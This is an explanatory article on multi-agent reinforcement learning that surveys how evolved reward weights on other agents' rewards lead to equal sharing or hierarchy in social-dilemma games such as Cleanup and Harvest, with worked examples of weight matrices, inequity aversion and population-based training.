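# How evolving reward weights produces fairness or hierarchy among learning agents

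## Learning agents, reward weights and evolutionary search

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. When several agents share a world, their designer must also decide whether each agent learns only from its own reward or also from the rewards of the others. People usually make this choice by hand, but an evolutionary search can automate it by trying many settings, keeping those that score well, and varying them.

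In a simple example, five agents gather apples in a shared field, and each apple is worth one point to the agent that picks it. Each agent learns from its own points plus some fraction of everyone else's, and a search over many generations sets those fractions. The group may end up valuing every apple equally and dividing the harvest evenly, or two agents may end up working so that the other three can eat. The outcome depends on what the search scores and what kind of work the field requires. No single experiment settles the matter, because researchers have mostly studied the evolution of these fractions separately from ranks among agents.

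### Reward, policy and a world with several learners

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. It is often a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input and outputs a probability for each action. At every time step the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted future rewards, in which a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a common value, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

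*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses the Markov game, the standard model for several agents. Each agent observes part of the world's state, and all agents act at once. Their combined actions determine each agent's own reward and the probability of each possible next state. This reward from the environment, before any weights are applied, is the raw reward. Each agent learns from its own observations and rewards.

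Learning is harder for an agent when the other agents are learning too. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) write one agent's environment as a function of all the other agents' policies. Whenever those policies change, the agent's environment in effect changes too, and behavior that used to be rewarded may no longer be.

A reward weight is the factor that sets how much an event, or another agent's reward, counts in an agent's learning signal. An agent with a weight of 0 on its neighbour's apples gets no learning signal from them. With a weight of 1, it has as much incentive to get an apple for its neighbour as for itself. An agent "cares" about another only in the sense that it gives weight to the other's reward. The weights for a whole group form a table called the weight matrix.

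### Evolution around learning

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulate prey that move about a walled arena and eat food, and predators that eat the prey. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of four quantities: what it eats, how hard it drives its motors, and how close the nearest prey and the nearest predator are. The four weights are the agent's genes.

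A newborn inherits its parent's reward weights but starts with a random neural network, so it has to learn a policy from scratch using the reward those weights define. It gains energy from food and loses energy by moving and by staying alive. An agent with little energy is likely to die, and an agent with plenty is likely to reproduce. Selection happens through survival and reproduction rather than a computed fitness score, so reward weights that lead an agent to learn to feed and escape well leave more copies. The program mutates each copy by adding random noise to the weights, usually in small amounts but occasionally in a large jump.

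The founders had reward weights close to zero, so they were nearly indifferent even to food. Over 10.24 million time steps, the prey went through about 470 to 500 generations, and the weight on eating became strongly positive in both species. In most runs, the prey also evolved a social reward, a positive weight on the sight of other prey, although Kanagawa and Doya ran only five random seeds per setting. This weight rewards prey for seeing others, not for others getting food. The experiment evolves reward weights but includes no sharing or ranks.

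Other researchers define fitness as an explicit score. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) use a slowly moving average of the points collected per episode. They wait four million agent steps before letting a set of reward weights compete, so that policies have time to adapt to it, and then copy the high scorers, sometimes raising or lowering a weight by 0.1. The next generation also inherits learned policies, which biological inheritance does not allow. Whether they count one agent's points or the whole group's has large consequences.

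All these designs operate on two timescales. Evolution slowly adjusts the reward weights, which set what an agent learns to seek. The agent cannot change these weights during its lifetime, but it learns more quickly how to get what they reward. It has to learn details such as the current location of food, because the weights don't encode them.

Abrantes and colleagues describe learning as an inner loop and evolution as an outer one, which takes a lot of computation because agents must learn for a long time before the search can judge a single set of weights. They also point out that when agents evolve together, each one's success depends on the others, so the best weights keep changing and the search has no clear fixed point to reach. This second difficulty seems to me a real problem for anyone who hopes to draw a stable conclusion from the final generation.

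### Early work on evolved rewards

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a population of creatures in a grid with plants, predators, walls, and trees for shelter. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network determined its moves and changed with experience. The evaluation network, which the creature inherited from its parents and which stayed fixed for life, converted its sensations into a single number for how good its situation was. When a move raised this number, the creature became more likely to repeat it.

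Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both evolution and learning far outlived the rest, but they gave few parameters and no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt their simulated world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps. With neural networks like the original ones, populations that combined evolution and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, only about 6% longer than the 1,015 steps for learning alone. Evolution alone averaged 837 steps, fewer than the 864 for agents that moved at random.

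*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) supplied the theory. It distinguishes between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness an outside observer uses to judge the agent's life. For a given agent, range of environments and fitness function, the optimal reward function is the one that yields the highest expected fitness when the agent spends its lifetime learning from it. This reward function need not resemble the fitness function.

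Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty experiment shows why the best reward can differ from fitness. An agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions by exhaustive rather than evolutionary search, and every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Functions that made relief from thirst too attractive did badly, because the agent avoided thirst but ate too seldom.

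In principle, the same lesson applies to groups. A neighbour's apple adds nothing directly to an agent's own fitness, just as water added nothing in the grid. But a search that scores only the agent's own apples could favour a reward weight on the neighbour's apples if a well-fed neighbour somehow increases the agent's own harvest. Otherwise, the weight only lowers the agent's fitness.

By November 2026, researchers had moved from evolving a few numbers to evolving whole programs. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, have language models write reward functions as Python code, train a policy on each, and test every policy under every reward. A reward survives only if the policy trained on it scores best under it and also beats random play. The method produced more varied behaviours than simpler ways of generating rewards, but its agents act alone, and no agent's reward includes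 another's.

### Cleanup and Harvest

To study sharing, researchers need a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Two such games have become standard. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) treats them as the canonical pair, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) bases its new test worlds on them, with shuffled maps and hidden rules. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents move on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15-square window, and each apple is worth one point.

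In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste builds up until it covers 40% of the river. Apples appear more slowly as waste increases, and stop appearing at 40%. Each episode begins with waste just above that level, so no apples appear until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent can't pick apples while it is at the river, so each agent does best if the others clean.

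In Harvest, apples regrow without any such chore, but only near other apples. The chance of regrowth at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares: 5% with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An apple therefore takes about 20 steps to regrow in a dense patch and about 200 with a single neighbour, while a stripped patch stays bare until the episode ends. The group does best if everyone holds back, but each agent has an incentive to take the last apple before another agent does.

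In both games, an agent can also fine another, losing 1 point itself and taking 50 from the target. Some versions of Harvest replace the fine with a beam that removes the target from play for a while. A healthy field in these versions does not prove that the agents are considerate. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports that in earlier work, agents learned to knock out their rivals, and the few that remained could pick at leisure while the field regrew.

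Ordinary selfish learners do badly in both games. Wang and colleagues found that such groups ended with a total near zero in Cleanup and about 400 apples in Harvest, which is what a group gets when everyone picks as fast as possible. Solving Harvest requires the same restraint from every agent, while solving Cleanup requires two different jobs, only one of which earns a reward. When Hughes and colleagues gave all five agents in Cleanup an aversion to being ahead of others, two agents in each group ended up doing much of the cleaning.

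### Three meanings of fairness

Fairness in such a group can refer to the weights, the outcomes or the selection rule, and fairness in one doesn't guarantee fairness in another. Weights are equal when every agent's learning signal counts everyone's reward the same. Outcomes are equal when all agents receive the same raw reward. A selection rule treats agents equally when it credits each one's success on the same terms.

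Outcomes are the easiest to measure. The usual equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, an economist's measure of inequality. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the absolute differences in reward over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by twice the number of agents times the group's total reward. A score of 1 means that every agent received the same reward. If three agents collect 100 apples each and two cleaners collect none, the score is 0.6. If one of the five takes everything, the score is 0.2, the lowest possible for five agents when no agent's total is negative.

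Equal weights allow such splits. An agent that values everyone's apples equally gets the same learning signal whoever collects them, so it has no reason to leave the river. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023), two agents in a clean-up game each received half of every reward. The one nearer the river became the cleaner and the other collected the apples. Kim and Sycara (2025) warn in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* that training on the group's collective return encourages some agents to clean all the time. The collective return does not change when apples move from one agent to another, which is why Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object that maximising total welfare can be efficient and still very unequal.

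Whether a half share is fair to the cleaner depends on whether the share is a payment or only a term in the learning signal. The cleaner eats only if the apples actually change hands; otherwise it has merely learned to work as though it did. Kim and Sycara therefore judge fairness by raw reward alone, while some earlier work counted gifts as income. The same group can look equal on one measure and unequal on the other.

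Equal outcomes are weak evidence about agents' reward weights. Five entirely selfish agents that strip a Harvest field at the same pace get a perfect equality score because they all end up equally poor.

An even-handed selection rule does not necessarily produce matching weights. Kanagawa and Doya's prey all lived under the same rules of birth and death, yet in one run the population split into two lineages after about five million steps. One kept to larger groups, while the other evolved a negative weight on seeing other prey, stayed more isolated, and turned away from predators more sharply. An even-handed rule can also ignore how the harvest is divided. If the search copies weights according to the group's total harvest, every apple counts the same no matter who picks it, so five agents with 60 apples each score the same as three with 100 and two with none.

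## How reward weights express equality or rank

The weight matrix, W, records who cares about whom in a group. Each row belongs to an agent that learns and each column to an agent whose reward may count. The entry w_ij is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's reward, so the diagonal holds the weights that agents put on their own rewards. *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) treats such a matrix as a social network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it cares about. If w_12 is 1 and w_21 is 0, an arrow runs from agent 1 to agent 2 but not back, so agent 1 works partly for agent 2 and gets nothing in return. W can express rank only because it allows such one-way ties.

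### Adding up the rewards

The simplest way to use W is a weighted sum. Agent i multiplies every agent's raw reward by the weight in its own row and adds up the results:

signal_i = w_i1 × r_1 + w_i2 × r_2 + … + w_iN × r_N

Suppose three agents collect raw rewards of 4, 2 and 1. The table shows this sum for the six networks that Haeri and colleagues tested, in which every weight is either 0 or 1. Most of the network names are theirs.

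| Weights | Agent 1 counts | Agent 2 counts | Agent 3 counts | Signals | Column sums of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 1 | 2 | 3 | (4, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Communitarian (all ones) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | (7, 7, 7) | (3, 3, 3) |
| Authoritarian | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | (5, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Collapsed authoritarian | 3 | 3 | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Tribal | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | (6, 3, 5) | (2, 2, 2) |
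| Collapsed tribal | 2 | 3 | 1 | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 1) |

Equal signals do not show that a weight matrix treats agents equally. Communitarian and collapsed authoritarian weights each give all three agents an identical signal, (7, 7, 7) in the communitarian group and (1, 1, 1) in the authoritarian one. If agent 2 got one more apple, every signal in the communitarian group would rise to 8, but the signals in the authoritarian group would not change, because only agent 3's apples count there.

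Column sums distinguish the two matrices because each sum is the total weight the group puts on one agent's reward. The sums are (3, 3, 3) for the communitarian matrix, which weights all agents' rewards equally, and (0, 0, 3) for the collapsed authoritarian matrix, which puts weight only on agent 3's reward.

A column sum still leaves out what an agent gives in return. Subtracting the agent's row sum corrects for this. The weight it puts on itself cancels, leaving care received minus care given. The result is (−1, −1, 2) under both authoritarian matrices and zero for every agent under the other four. Every tie between agents in the tribal matrices is one-way, but the ties run in a circle, from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, so no agent ranks above the others. The subtraction assumes that all the rows are on a similar scale, because multiplying a row by ten makes that agent's signal larger without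 changing its priorities.

The equality score, by contrast, uses the raw rewards. The differences between 4, 2 and 1 are 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 12 when each pair is counted in both orders. Dividing by 42 (2 × 3 agents × 7 points) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.286 and an equality score of 0.714. The score is the same for all six matrices because the weights don't change the raw rewards. They can affect equality only later, by changing how the agents behave. If the formula used the weighted signals instead, the authoritarian group would score 1, the maximum, because all its agents receive the same signal.

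Scores from different papers are not always comparable. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) divide by the number of agents minus one, so that a group in which one agent takes everything scores exactly 0. With their formula, the same three rewards score 0.571.

Some researchers start from transfers of reward instead of care, and the two run in opposite directions. A transfer from agent 1 to agent 3 makes agent 3 care about agent 1, because an agent that receives half of another's reward has a reason to help it succeed. In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each agent divides its reward between itself and its neighbours in shares that add up to one. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses a similar table of transfers. Among the tables that make cooperation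 every player's best choice, it looks for the one that lets the player who keeps least keep as much as possible. Under this scheme each apple counts exactly once across the group, so every column of W adds up to 1 and column sums cannot show a ranking.

### Multiplying the rewards

In their own experiment, Haeri and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted product, which they found worked much better. Each agent raises every reward to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

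signal_i = r_1^w_i1 × r_2^w_i2 × … × r_N^w_iN

A weight of 0 turns a reward into 1, so it doesn't affect the product. With communitarian weights, rewards of 4, 2 and 1 give every agent a signal of 8. If agent 3's reward falls from 1 to 0.1, the weighted sum falls only from 7 to 6.1, while the product falls from 8 to 0.8. If agent 3's reward is 0, the product is 0 however well the others do.

The product also rises most when the agent with the least gains. One more apple adds 1 to the sum no matter who picks it, but it raises the product from 8 to 10 if it goes to agent 1, to 12 if it goes to agent 2, and to 16 if it goes to agent 3. With the total fixed at 7, the product peaks at about 12.7, when all three agents receive the same amount. Communitarian weights therefore push agents towards an equal division of the harvest under a product, but leave them indifferent to how it is divided under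 a sum.

Only agents with a positive weight get this protection. If agent 1 is authoritarian, it multiplies its own reward by agent 3's but not agent 2's, so its signal is ruined if it neglects agent 3 and unaffected if it neglects agent 2.

Wei and colleagues borrow a function from economics that connects the weighted sum and the weighted product. It raises each reward to a power ρ, takes the weighted sum, and then raises the result to the power 1/ρ. At ρ = 1, this is the weighted sum. If the weights add up to one, the function approaches the weighted product as ρ nears 0. As ρ falls towards negative infinity, it approaches the smallest reward. For rewards of 4, 2 and 1 with a weight of one third each, the value falls from 2.33 at ρ = 1 to 2 as ρ nears 0, and then towards 1.

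Wei and colleagues varied ρ for pairs of agents in Cleanup, with each agent giving a weight of 0.3 to its own future rewards and 0.7 to its partner's. When they lowered ρ from 1 to −0.2, the pairs did about as much cleaning as before but divided both the cleaning and the apples more evenly. In a harder version, where half of all attempts to clean failed, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with ρ at 0.2, and the equality score was 0.77. When the agents learned from their average reward instead, one agent did all the cleaning in every run, and the score was 0.06. Because this comparison changed the weights as well as the rule for combining rewards, the trials that varied only ρ are better evidence of the rule's effect.

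Multiplying agents' rewards does not work when the rewards are negative. If two agents each lose 50 points, the product of their rewards is plus 2,500. Wei and colleagues avoid this by combining gains and losses separately, and in the experiment by Haeri and colleagues no raw reward falls below zero.

### Six hand-set networks

In that experiment, three agents move around a flat space as elastic bodies that can push one another. An agent earns a reward for being near any of three fixed landmarks. The reward peaks at 1 at the landmark, falls to about 0.67 at a distance of 0.2, and is zero beyond that. The agents start at random positions. Haeri and colleagues slowed agent 3 so much that it might not reach a landmark within an episode. They trained the agents for 500,000 episodes under each network and then ran 5,000 test episodes.

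The product rule is severe in this setting because an agent away from the landmarks earns zero reward. A communitarian agent therefore gets no signal unless every agent is at a landmark at the same moment, and an authoritarian agent 1 gets none unless agent 3 is also at a landmark.

With self-interested weights, the two fast agents, 1 and 2, quickly learned to reach landmarks, and they pushed agent 3 away from a closer one when that benefited them. Agent 3 ended up earning less than it had at the start, when it moved randomly. With communitarian weights, agent 2 learned to push agent 3 close to a landmark before heading for another, while agent 1 stayed out of their way. All three then earned similar rewards, though agents 1 and 2 earned less than they had with self-interested weights.

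With authoritarian weights, one or both of the fast agents likewise helped agent 3 to a landmark and then went to landmarks of their own. Under the collapsed version, the fast agents put no weight on themselves, so they had no reason to go to landmarks of their own. They moved agent 3 into place and then either hovered nearby, making small adjustments to its position, or wandered off. Their own raw rewards were minimal.

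The tribal circle produced roughly even rewards. Without self-interest, it failed because agent 3 was too slow to help agent 1, which did badly. Agent 2 pushed agent 3 to a landmark and stayed beside it. Haeri and colleagues had also expected agent 1 to push agent 2 towards a landmark, but they never saw this, perhaps because the two were equally fast. Agent 3 was the one that gained, although all three agents received the same total weight in this network.

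The experiment doesn't separate the effect of rank from that of speed, because agent 3 is both the slowest agent and at the top of the authoritarian networks. The fast agents also helped it under communitarian weights, so some of the help it got under authoritarian weights may have been due to its slowness and not its rank. Haeri and colleagues write that a slow agent lower in the hierarchy gets no such help, but none of their six networks has a slow agent in that position.

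Haeri and colleagues imposed ranks on the agents and observed how they behaved. They set every weight by hand and kept it fixed, and they listed evolving networks, fractional weights and negative weights as future work.

### Inequity aversion

A full matrix needs 25 weights for five agents and 100 for ten. Two forms from research on human behaviour need only one or two numbers per agent.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed inequity aversion in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often turn down unfair gains. In the version that Hughes and colleagues adapted for learning agents, an agent starts from its own reward and loses something for every gap between itself and the others:

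U_i = r_i − α_i/(N−1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β_i/(N−1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Both sums run over all the other agents. The first adds up how far others are ahead, and α_i sets the strength of what Hughes and colleagues loosely call envy. The second adds up how far others are behind, and β_i sets the strength of what they call guilt. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With rewards of 4, 2 and 1, those values barely reduce the leader's signal, to about 3.9, but push the other two down to about −3.0 and −9.

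Inequity aversion amounts to a weight matrix whose entries change with the agents' relative rewards. In this example, agent 2 puts a weight of −2.5 on agent 1's reward, because agent 1 is ahead, and 0.025 on agent 3's, because agent 3 is behind. If agents 1 and 3 swapped places, the weights would swap too. Inequity aversion cannot express a lasting rank, because an agent gives positive weight only to agents poorer than itself and would stop supporting a favourite that pulled ahead of it. Agents can differ in α and β, which makes some more considerate than others, but neither parameter can direct care towards a particular agent.

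In games that unfold over time, one agent may pick an apple many steps before another does, so comparing their rewards at a single moment would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues let the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. With this change, envy and guilt suited different games. In Harvest, one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the field productive, because it fined the others when they overpicked, but the fines greatly reduced the group's reward. In Cleanup, envy did not help, and guilt helped only when guilty agents made up a large part of the group. Hughes and colleagues describe guilty agents as quite exploitable.

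Hughes and colleagues also built small games for two agents in separate rooms. In one, the agent that started with fewer apples could press a button to destroy the apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, while selfish agents never did because they had nothing to gain. In another game, guilty agents gave away some of their own apples. Inequity aversion can therefore make a group more equal by destroying rewards as well as by sharing them. A matrix of positive weights never encourages destruction for its own sake, because any lost apple lowers the reward signal of every agent that counts it. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution would produce inequity aversion in learning agents.

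### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes competitive people as wanting the largest lead over others, prosocial people as wanting the highest combined total, and altruists as wanting the most for everyone else.

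*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) expresses this preference as an angle, the arctangent of the other agents' average reward divided by the agent's own. An agent that has all the reward is at 0°, one whose reward equals the others' average is at 45°, and one that has none while others have some is at 90°. If three agents have rewards of 4, 2 and 1, their angles are about 21°, 51° and 72°. Each agent also has a target angle, and it learns from its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the gap between its target and actual angles.

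Because the angle depends only on the others' average, an agent cannot favour one companion over another. Rank is possible only if the agents have different targets. If agents 1 and 2 aim for 90° and agent 3 aims for 0°, agent 3 receives more care than it gives. Agents 1 and 2 may keep helping agent 3 even after it becomes the richest, whereas a guilty agent would stop. But agent 1 cannot serve agent 3 without also serving agent 2, so a chain of command, or any loyalty to a particular agent, requires the full matrix.

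The outcome can still be very unequal. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, picking five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate apple patches. In Harvest, all-altruist groups (90°) collected 1,553 points on average, against 588 for selfish groups, but scored 0.29 for equality, against 0.90 for the selfish groups. In Cleanup, the altruists' equality score was 0.41. Even when every agent prefers the others to have the apples, some agent has to take them, and a few agents specialised in taking while the rest worked for them. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in pairs of agents. Equality of both rewards and work fell sharply once agents put almost no weight on themselves. Hierarchies can also form among agents that give each other no weight at all.

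In Cleanup, McKee and colleagues found that populations with targets scattered around 75° collected 1,939 points with an equality score of 0.87, while the uniform altruists collected 564. In the Harvest version, equality rose to 0.76 but the total fell to 1,168. They credit the diversity of targets for the gain, but they trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so it could also come from a milder altruism that leaves every agent some interest in its own apples. At 45°, where they tested both kinds of population, mixing the targets made little difference in Cleanup, with totals of 6 and 1.

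Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, suggest that evolution may select for mixed orientations, given how well the mixed populations did. This is a reasonable guess, but McKee and colleagues fixed the target orientations in advance. A population can also do well as a whole while its most generous members do badly, and a search that scored agents individually would then remove them.

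### Weights that follow a position in a network

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, object that Haeri and colleagues tested their networks only where agents had little reason to exploit each other. Gao and Ventresca applied the idea to Harvest and Cleanup. They start from a network of two-way ties and apply one rule to all the agents, rather than setting each weight separately. Under the neighbour rule, an agent adds the rewards of everyone it has a tie with to its own. Under the clique rule, it adds only the rewards of neighbours with whom it forms a closed triangle. Under the critical-connection rule, it adds the rewards of agents on its shortest path to the agent that lies on the largest number of shortest paths between others. They tried seven networks of five agents and three larger ones, with five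 random seeds for each combination.

The results are clearest in the star, where a hub has ties to four outer agents that have no ties to each other. Under the neighbour rule, the hub's reward signal includes the rewards of all four outer agents, and each of their signals includes the hub's reward. The hub did worst, even though its reward has the most total weight across the group, with a column sum of 5 compared with 2 for each outer agent. In Cleanup, it became a full-time cleaner with all five seeds, probably because a clean river produces apples for everyone and only the hub's signal counts everyone's apples.

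The critical-connection rule changes only the hub's weights. The outer agents still give weight to the hub's reward, but the hub gives weight only to its own. This is the authoritarian matrix with two more agents at the bottom. Under this rule, the hub hardly cleaned and collected more than any other agent.

Gao and Ventresca publish an index of how much reward goes to agents that connect otherwise separate parts of the network. In a star, this index depends only on the hub's share of the reward, so the share can be calculated from it. An equal share would be 20%. Under the neighbour rule, the hub took about 3% of the group's reward in Harvest and none in Cleanup. Under the critical-connection rule, it took about 38% in Harvest and 66% in Cleanup, though the Cleanup figure varied widely between runs. The hub's column sum is 5 under both rules, so it cannot explain the change. Care received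 minus care given fits the change better, since it rises from 0 for the hub under the neighbour rule to 4 under the critical-connection rule.

The clique rule can place an egalitarian group beside selfish neighbours. In a five-agent network shaped like a house, three agents form a triangle and care about one another, while the other two care only about themselves. These two outsiders collected more than the triangle's members in both games. In Cleanup, some of the triangle's members cleaned while others picked apples, and the outsiders picked apples without cleaning. In Harvest, one member of the triangle typically fined other agents several times as often as its partners did, and lost reward by doing so. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment on the group's behalf. The outsiders issued about as many fines, roughly 20 on the same measure, which Gao and Ventresca interpret as selfish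 competition. Both interpretations fit the agents' weights, but the number of fines alone is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

Gao and Ventresca held the weights fixed in nearly all their runs. In one test, on the house network in Harvest, they combined the three rules and used population-based training, a small evolutionary search, to adjust the weight on each. The group's total reached about 151, compared with about 112 for the neighbour rule, the best of the three when used alone. The search tuned only the three rule weights, not the individual ties. Gao and Ventresca compare the results only by the group's total, which doesn't show how evenly the agents divided the apples.

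## Whose success counts when weights are selected

An evolutionary search can score reward weights by the points of the agent that carries them or by the points of the whole group. Wang and colleagues compared the two (posted 2018, published 2019). In their experiment, five agents played Cleanup and Harvest, with no imposed ranks, while evolution set how much each cared about the others' rewards. They varied who owned the weights, how agents met their partners, and whose points decided which weights the search copied. When each agent owned its weights and met random partners, the agents stayed selfish. Groups cooperated when the search put cooperators together, and also when it gave all five agents the same weights and scored those weights on the group's total.

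### A reward network with fourteen numbers

Each agent in the experiment learns from its raw reward plus a second term, which a very small neural network computes from everyone's recent rewards:

signal_i = r_i + v_1 × max(0, a_1 · f_i + b_1) + v_2 × max(0, a_2 · f_i + b_2)

The list f_i holds five numbers, one per player, with agent i's own number first. The network has two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the five numbers by its own five weights (a_1 or a_2), adds the results and a constant b, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The output weights v_1 and v_2 set how much each unit adds to or subtracts from the learning signal. Evolution therefore sets 14 numbers: ten first-layer weights, two constants and two output weights.

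The five numbers in f_i are running totals that fade, like those of Hughes and colleagues. At every step, each player's total shrinks to 0.975 of its value and then grows by the reward the player just received. An apple adds 1, and about half of that is left after 27 steps.

When both hidden units are active, the weight on player j's running total is v_1 × a_1j + v_2 × a_2j. If one unit falls to zero, its term drops out. The network therefore works like one row of a weight matrix whose entries can change with how much everyone has been eating. Even small entries can have a large effect, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Wang and colleagues used, a weight of 0.035 on a co-player's total makes each of that player's apples worth about one point of learning signal.

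In a second version, the network receives predictions instead of running totals. Each agent learns to estimate its own future raw reward, and the network combines the five estimates. Agents therefore respond to what others expect to earn, rather than to what others have already earned, as in the first version.

### Copying weights during training

The search is a form of population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune a learning program's settings while it learns. Many learners train in parallel. From time to time, a learner that is doing badly copies the neural network and settings of a better one, randomly changes the settings, and continues learning. No learner starts from scratch, so the search takes no longer than a single training run.

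The score that decides who copies whom can differ from what the learners try to maximise. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a learner whose score is highest when two numbers are zero, but whose own objective gives each number an adjustable weight. With weights of 1 and 0, it reduces only the first number, and its score stops rising at about 0.4, below the maximum of 1.2. If another learner copies it and then changes the weights, the second number can fall too.

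Population-based training finds a schedule of settings rather than one best setting, so the final reward weights suit agents that have already learned under earlier ones. Wang and colleagues report no test in which new agents learn from scratch under the final weights. Their results show that evolving the weights during training leads to cooperation, but not that the final weights would produce it by themselves.

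The search kept a population of 50 agents and ran 500 copies of the game at once. Each copy drew five agents, played one episode of 1,000 steps, and drew again. Fitness was the moving average mentioned earlier, calculated from apples minus fines. Each new episode counted for a thousandth of the average, so one lucky episode hardly mattered. The search changed reward weights in steps of 0.1. It also evolved each agent's learning rate and tendency to explore, raising or lowering these by 20% at a time.

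### Weights owned by each agent

In the simplest arrangement, each agent has its own reward network, plays with random partners, and passes on its network according to the points it earns itself. These agents did no better than agents without a reward network in Cleanup, and moderately better in Harvest.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a caring agent cleans the river when it could have picked 10 apples, and the cleaner water grows 30 extra apples, which all five agents share equally. The caring agent gains 6 apples and loses 10, so it ends up 4 behind. Each partner gains 6, and the group gains 20. Partners are random, so selfish agents receive this help about as often as caring ones do. In a population of 50, caring agents therefore score about 4.5 apples less than selfish ones on average, whether there are two caring agents or forty. The extra half apple arises because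 a caring agent cannot be its own partner, so it has slightly fewer caring partners on average. The search keeps copying the selfish agents until no caring ones are left.

It seems unlikely that the search never came across cooperative weights. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much agents must share before a selfish group starts to cooperate. Seven agents each kept a fixed share of their own reward and divided the rest equally among the other six. The groups earned the most reward in total once agents kept about 29% in a version of Harvest and 25% in Cleanup. At those levels, an agent's own apple counts 2.5 times as much as another agent's in Harvest, and twice as much in Cleanup.

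In the evolved network, a weight of 0.035 on all five running totals would give the same two-to-one ratio. Values of about 0.2 in both layers are enough, and the search could reach them in a few steps of 0.1. The two experiments differ in group size and learning algorithm, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that selection removed cooperative weights that the search could easily have found.

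Individual selection can still produce social weights that benefit the agent carrying them. In most runs of Kanagawa and Doya's prey simulation, agents evolved a positive weight on seeing other agents, apparently as a defence against predators. In a version with stationary pitfalls and no predators, that weight became negative in every run. Company no longer offered protection, and the other agents still competed for food.

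Caring about another's reward can also benefit an agent if its partners notice. In the model of *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), players know how altruistic their partner is and adjust their behaviour to it, so selection on individual success can favour altruism. The agents in the Cleanup and Harvest experiment had information about one another's rewards but not one another's weights, and they could not recognise a partner from an earlier episode.

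### Cooperators matched with cooperators

Wang and colleagues next gave each agent its own network, as before, but matched agents with partners instead of choosing partners at random. They ranked agents by recent cooperation and grouped those ranked next to each other. In Cleanup, they measured cooperation by the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, they measured it by how far the agent's points fell below the average for all players.

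With matching, group totals became very high in both games. When five carriers meet in the invented example, each gives up 10 apples and receives 30, for a net gain of 20, while five selfish agents gain nothing. The search now copies the carriers, even though selection is still based only on individual points. Hamilton's rule, the biologists' condition for help between relatives, also depends on this kind of assortment.

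When the agents had no reward network, matched groups did as badly as random ones. This is probably because an agent's learning signal covers only the current episode, while the benefit of cleaning, better partners, comes in the next one. Even if the search copied a policy that cleaned, selfish learning would soon undo it. A weight on others' rewards makes cleaning worthwhile within the episode, so both learning and copying favor it.

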